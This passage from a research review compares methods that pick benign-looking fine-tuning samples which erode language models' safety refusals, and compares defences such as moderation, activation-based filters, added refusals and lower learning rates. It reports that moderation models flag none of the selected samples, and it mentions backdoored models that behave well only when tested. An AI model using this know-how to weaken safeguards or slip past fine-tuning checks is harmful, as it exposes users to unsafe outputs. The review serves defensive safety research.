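| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 48.4, 34.7, 7.3, 36.4, 20.9 | 71.3, 29.5, 10.2, 7.3, 2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.9, 1.5, 7.1, 7.1, 25.8 | 50.9, 19.1, 18.7, 7.3, 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 22.9, 38.7, 27.6, 27.6, 27.6 | 79.8, 57.3, 37.5, 5.3, 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 77.3, 32.6, 31.8, 56.4, 38.9 | 65.8, 27.3, 25.5, 9.6, 0.4 |
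| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 3.5, 4.6, 0.9, 7.1, 1.6 | 45.3, 14.7, 5.5, 2.6, 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 3.6, 0.6, 2.7, 5.8, 4.7 | 30.0, 1.5, 2.0, 0.0, 0.2 |

Harm did not fall steadily with Self-Inf-N rank in any of the six settings, and the top-ranked subset was the most harmful in only two. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, the order of harm was nearly the reverse of the ranking. The results also depended on the benchmark. The top Dolly subset for Qwen3-8B did the most damage in the table, but on HEx-PHI it did less than three of the other four subsets. Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca was the only setting where the top subset was the most harmful on all three benchmarks that Wang and colleagues used.

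With SQSD, the rate fell steadily from the top-ranked subset to the bottom one in 10 of 12 settings, counting both danger directions. The scores also carried over between models. Scores from Qwen3-8B correctly ranked Dolly samples for Qwen3-32B, where the rate fell from 28.9% for the top subset to 2.0% for the bottom one.

This test is harder than the one Guan and colleagues used. They claimed that the top 100 samples are dangerous, and their results suggest that the effect weakens beyond that number. A score could identify 100 very damaging samples without predicting much about the next 900. That would explain why the top subset did little damage, but not why the bottom subset did nearly nine times as much.

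Wang and colleagues also trained differently, using LoRA and ten passes over each subset. When they repeated one SQSD test with full-parameter fine-tuning at a lower learning rate, the top subset's rate was 10.7% instead of 71.3%. The low Self-Inf-N figures for Llama-2-7B-Chat therefore don't refute the original result on that model. Li and colleagues reproduced that result under matching conditions.

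Wang and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, and it affected the comparison. SQSD needs a starting point for its gradients, which they took from partway through a trial training run. An appendix explains that they usually chose the point where safety was most sensitive to movement along the danger direction, but in three of the 12 settings they chose another because the first gave scores that did not predict the damage consistently. Adjusting a method after seeing how well it predicts makes its success rate look better than it would on new data, and there is no sign that they adjusted Self-Inf-N in the same way.

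That is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Between the top and bottom subsets, the attack success rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points with SQSD and 6 with Self-Inf-N. But a much simpler method, which ranks samples by a reward model's rating of their text and uses no gradients, came close to SQSD, with an average fall of 44 points.

Wang and colleagues also computed SQSD for Dolly on Qwen3-8B without scaling the updates to length 1, so that size counted as well as direction. The rate for the top subset dropped from 71.3% to 13.1%, and the middle subset became the most harmful, at 41.3%. Including size made the ranking much worse, apparently because it favoured short answers again. The answers in the new top subset averaged 12 tokens.

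They also ranked samples by answer length alone and found that the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, did the least damage, with a rate of 1.8%. By contrast, Guan and colleagues had found that answers of fewer than four tokens were very damaging to Llama-2-7B-Chat. The studies used different models, but the difference in judges may matter as much. A model trained on one-word answers tends to give one-word answers to harmful requests, and Llama Guard may rate these as safe where GPT-4 would rate them as harmful.

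### Other evidence, and the age of the models

Evidence that does not depend on Self-Inf-N also supports the broader claim that some benign samples do far more damage than others. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 samples ranked by several other scores. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on the Dolly samples ranked highest by Bidirectional Anchor produced an attack success rate of 79.3% on HEx-PHI, compared with 9.7% for random samples.

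The same experiments show that a particular ranking can be unreliable. Bidirectional Anchor's bottom 1,000 Dolly samples also did more damage than random ones, with a rate of 34.8%. The method's top Alpaca samples did slightly less damage than random ones on Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues also found that damaging samples tended to be open-ended questions with longer answers, nearly the opposite of what plain self-influence selects.

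All of the models in these tests are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The best-supported result for Self-Inf-N concerns Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta released in July 2023. The largest model in any of its tests, Llama-2-70B-Chat, dates from the same month, and the newest, Qwen3-8B, from April 2025. Li and colleagues found that the selected samples had little effect on Llama-3-8B, but their results do not show that newer models resist this kind of damage better. Ordinary Dolly data raised that model's harmfulness score to 2.74, compared with 2.25 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, even though Llama 3 was fine-tuned at a lower learning rate.

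## Which defences work

Defences can act on the data before training, on the training itself or on the finished model. All of them depend on whoever runs the training to apply them. They can protect honest users and fine-tuning services, but an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can leave them out.

### Content moderation

The obvious check on an uploaded dataset is to scan it for harmful text. Guan and colleagues ran three moderation models on 100 openly harmful examples and 100 samples that Self-Inf-N selected.

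| Moderation model | Harmful examples flagged | Self-Inf-N samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 91 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 94 | 0 |
| WildGuard | 95 | 0 |

The zeros are correct, because a moderation model judges whether a text is harmful and "Moon River" is not. A more accurate moderation model would still pass these samples. Whether training on them weakens refusals also depends on the model being trained and the training settings, which are not part of the moderation model's input. In tests by Li, Chen and colleagues, Self-Inf-N's selections badly damaged the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat but had little effect on Llama-3-8B, so a label based on the text alone could hardly be right for both.

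Moderation models also give a probability that a text is unsafe, which is more informative than the label. Zhang and colleagues ranked Dolly by Llama Guard 3's probabilities and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the top 1,000 samples. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI was 71.4%, not far below the rates for the specialised methods they tested. But fine-tuning on the bottom 1,000 samples still gave a rate of 44.5%, so removing the top-ranked samples would leave many damaging ones in the data.

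### Filters for risky benign samples

A useful filter has to predict how a sample will affect a model. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes LARF, a four-step method that does this using activations, the numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next.

1. Strengthen and weaken each layer's weights by 10% and 20%, and count how many harmless requests from a special test set the model wrongly refuses. Keep the layer where the count changes most.
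2. Give the model a set of harmful requests with harmful answers, then the same requests with refusals. Record that layer's activations at the last token and average them within each set.
3. Score every candidate sample by the cosine similarity of its activations to the harmful average, minus their similarity to the refusal average.
4. Remove the samples with the highest scores.

Step 3 uses the same subtraction as Bidirectional Anchor, but LARF needs no gradients. LARF took half an hour on one GPU to score Alpaca, compared with three hours on four GPUs for Bidirectional Anchor.

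Li, Li and colleagues used LARF to remove 2,000 of 10,000 samples from coding, medical and maths datasets. Task performance stayed within about a point of its level after random removal, but safety improved only slightly. On DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests chosen because fine-tuned models often answer them, the attack success rate averaged 20.1% across nine combinations of model and dataset, compared with 22.8% after random removal. The researchers acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety.

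LARF's ranking also works better on some models than on others. In tests by Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the top-ranked Dolly samples led to an attack success rate of 84.2%, compared with 1.1% for the bottom-ranked samples. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, both sets did little damage, and the difference between them was small.

Zhang and colleagues based their own filter, DataShield, on a comparison of Llama-3-8B's activations before and after benign fine-tuning. They measured the change along two directions, one that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and one that separates compliance from refusal. On harmful prompts, the activations moved only slightly along the first direction but a long way towards compliance along the second. Harmful and harmless prompts also remained easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tuned model still recognises harmful requests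 but complies more, although activations show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Yong and Bach similarly found that their reasoning models could still label such requests as unsafe.

DataShield scores samples by how far they push a model towards compliance.

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each with a complying answer and a refusal. At every layer, average the activations over each answer's tokens, then subtract the average for refusals from the average for complying answers. The result is the compliance direction.
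2. Choose the layer where this direction separates the two kinds of answer most cleanly.
3. For each training sample, measure how much further its answer lies along the compliance direction than the answer the model would have given. Generating that second answer for every sample would be slow, so the activation at the prompt's last token stands in for it.
4. Rank the samples by this difference and remove the top 20%.

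Like self-influence, step 3 measures how far a sample departs from the model's own behaviour, but it counts only departures towards compliance. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4 for Llama-3.1-8B, with 10,000 samples from each dataset before filtering.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 11.00% | 11.00% |
| All 10,000 samples | 61.75% | 80.50% |
| Bidirectional Anchor's top 20% removed | 52.00% | 71.50% |
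| LARF's top 20% removed | 39.50% | 50.25% |
| DataShield's top 20% removed | 32.50% | 47.00% |

DataShield did best, but about half of the damage remained. The results for Zhang and colleagues' other two models are less reliable, because some rows of figures are identical for both. Their random control on HEx-PHI is also doubtful, because for each of the three models the rate is exactly the same after training on random Alpaca samples as on random Dolly samples. For Llama-3-8B trained on random Dolly samples, they report 9.7%, whereas Li, Li and colleagues found 31.4%. Bidirectional Anchor's large advantage over random selection in these tests is therefore probably exaggerated.

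Zhang and colleagues did not measure how useful the models trained on the filtered data were. The filter tends to drop open-ended questions with long answers and to keep classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage, so a customer who wants a model that writes well may lose some of the most valuable training data.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) do report usefulness for a second method with the same name, in *DataShield: Uncovering Risky Fine-Tuning Data Across LLMs*. They score each sample with three models and average the results. The scoring uses the 16 main directions in which safe answers vary and the 16 in which harmful answers vary, rather than comparing a sample with one average for each kind. They then remove the riskiest 20% of samples and fine-tune four other models on the rest.

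Averaged over these models, both datasets and two safety tests, the attack success rate was 48.0% without filtering, 42.4% after random removal and 15.1% with their filter. The next-best method, from *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to samples that bring the training data closer to safe examples and further from harmful ones. It reached 23.7%. The new filter barely affected usefulness, lowering the win rate on a test of general instructions from 68.1% to 67.7%. These are the best results of any filter here, but they come from the filter's own developers.

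Fine-tuning on only the samples that look safest can still make a model less safe. Roh and colleagues fine-tuned audio models on the harmless samples that lay farthest from harmful content. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, complied with 0.19% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, and this rate rose in most conditions.

None of these comparisons of filters includes Self-Inf-N. *Antibody* (2026), a paper about defences, lists it as an attack rather than a data filter. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues' ranking experiment, the score predicted harm so unreliably that it would probably make a poor filter.

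It is also unclear whether the other filters would catch Self-Inf-N's selections. Three of the five Dolly selections that Guan and colleagues print are information extraction or questions about a supplied passage, which DataShield usually ranks as low risk. Five samples are too few to tell, but it would be easy to test the filters on Self-Inf-N's selections.

### Adding safety examples

A service can also keep the customer's data unchanged and add examples of safe behaviour. Guan and colleagues added 5, 10, 20 or 40 such examples, taken from one of two sources, to the Self-Inf-N samples. Even five examples lowered the harmfulness score with either source.

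Beyond that, adding more examples from a dataset by Bianchi and colleagues (2023) lowered the score further, while adding more from BeaverTails sometimes raised it slightly. Most of the Bianchi examples explicitly refuse a harmful request. BeaverTails also contains harmless answers that aren't refusals, such as an explanation of how Greenland got its name. Guan and colleagues suggest that such neutral answers give the model little guidance on harmful requests. This fits the idea of shallow alignment, since only examples of refusals train the model to begin its answer by refusing.

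The added refusals also partly replace the ones that Guan and colleagues filtered out of Dolly and Alpaca. Fine-tuning on a customer's dataset that already includes some refusals may therefore weaken a model's safety less than these experiments suggest.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples can make a model reject harmless requests. The method may also need careful tuning, because in *AsFT* (2025), adding safety examples in the way Bianchi and colleagues proposed kept harmfulness low only within a narrow range of learning rates. *AsFT* presents a competing defence, so its authors had an interest in showing this weakness.

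### Alternating between safety data and user data

Lisa, a method that Huang, Hu and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the safety data separate from the customer's data and alternates between them.

1. Train for a few steps on alignment data.
2. Train for a few steps on the user's data.
3. Repeat until training ends.

The method also penalises large changes in the weights since the last switch, so that neither phase undoes too much of the other's training.

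Guan and colleagues found that combining alignment steps on BeaverTails with steps on user data did not reduce harmfulness much at any ratio. They then used a version of BeaverTails with refusals as answers. The harmfulness score was 1.52 with 2 alignment steps for every 18 user steps, 1.17 with an equal split, and 1.01 with 18 alignment steps for every 2 user steps. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored about 1.17 before fine-tuning. Without a defence, fine-tuning on the selected samples had produced scores of 3.47 and 3.71.

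These results appear only in an appendix and are hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that "most existing mitigation strategies fail". Moderation failed, as did Lisa with its default data, but both methods that trained the model on explicit refusals worked. The paper's impact statement also describes added safety data as potentially useful.

It is less certain how well the defences worked, because Guan and colleagues did not report utility for any of the defended models. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would get the best possible harmfulness score, 1. The 18-to-2 setting uses alignment data for 90% of its training steps, so the model may have learned little from the customer's data. The 2-to-18 setting is more promising because it uses only a tenth of the training for safety and still removes most of the damage.

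### Lower learning rates

The simplest change to training is to lower the learning rate, which Guan and colleagues suggest as a protection. They found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate before levelling off. They did not test how well a model trained at the lower rate would learn a customer's task.

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that the loss of safety after fine-tuning on harmless data often comes from poor training settings rather than an unavoidable trade-off. In experiments on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, adjusting the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps cut the attack success rate from 16% to under 5%. The 16% matches Qi and colleagues' original result for Llama 2 on Alpaca, so the settings in that experiment may have caused some of the loss of safety.

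Keeping a running average of the weights during training holds the model closer to its original state. This lowered the safety risk further below that of standard fine-tuning, with comparable task performance.

Lowering the learning rate need not make fine-tuning much less useful to an honest customer. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that a higher learning rate on Alpaca made a model slightly less safe but much less helpful. However, that model had received special training to resist forgetting, which may explain why its safety fell so little.

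These two papers used ordinary data, so they don't show whether a lower learning rate stops selected outliers. The best evidence on that comes from Li, Chen and colleagues, who tested two models at a lower rate. The selected samples did little damage, but openly harmful examples still did a great deal. A service that lowers the learning rate would therefore still need to moderate its customers' data.

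### What fine-tuning services check

A fine-tuning job with only 100 samples would look normal, although Guan and colleagues thought it would be impractical and might raise suspicion. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of 10 examples, recommends starting with 50 and says that improvements appear with 50 to 100.

*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three current checks: filtering the training data, testing the tuned model and moderating its use. It cites OpenAI and Microsoft for the tests. The paper warns that an attacker can train a model to behave well in tests and misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Outlier samples create no such trigger. The damage shows up on ordinary harmful requests such as those in HEx-PHI, so testing the tuned model could detect it even if the training data looked harmless.

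Microsoft's Azure OpenAI documentation from about early 2025 describes checks on both the data and the model. A training job fails if the data contains harmful content above a set severity. After training, Azure tests the model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. The samples that Self-Inf-N selects would probably pass the first check, but the second could catch the resulting model, depending on the test requests and the threshold.

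OpenAI's current documentation on safety checks refers developers to separate safeguards for fine-tuning. A thread on its developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, shows that these safeguards have included tests of the tuned model. A customer had trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, and the model failed OpenAI's safety evaluation. The customer then retrained with the same settings on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, and the new model also failed.

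A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again, which suggests the evaluation was at fault. But harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, so a failed test on such data is not necessarily a false alarm.
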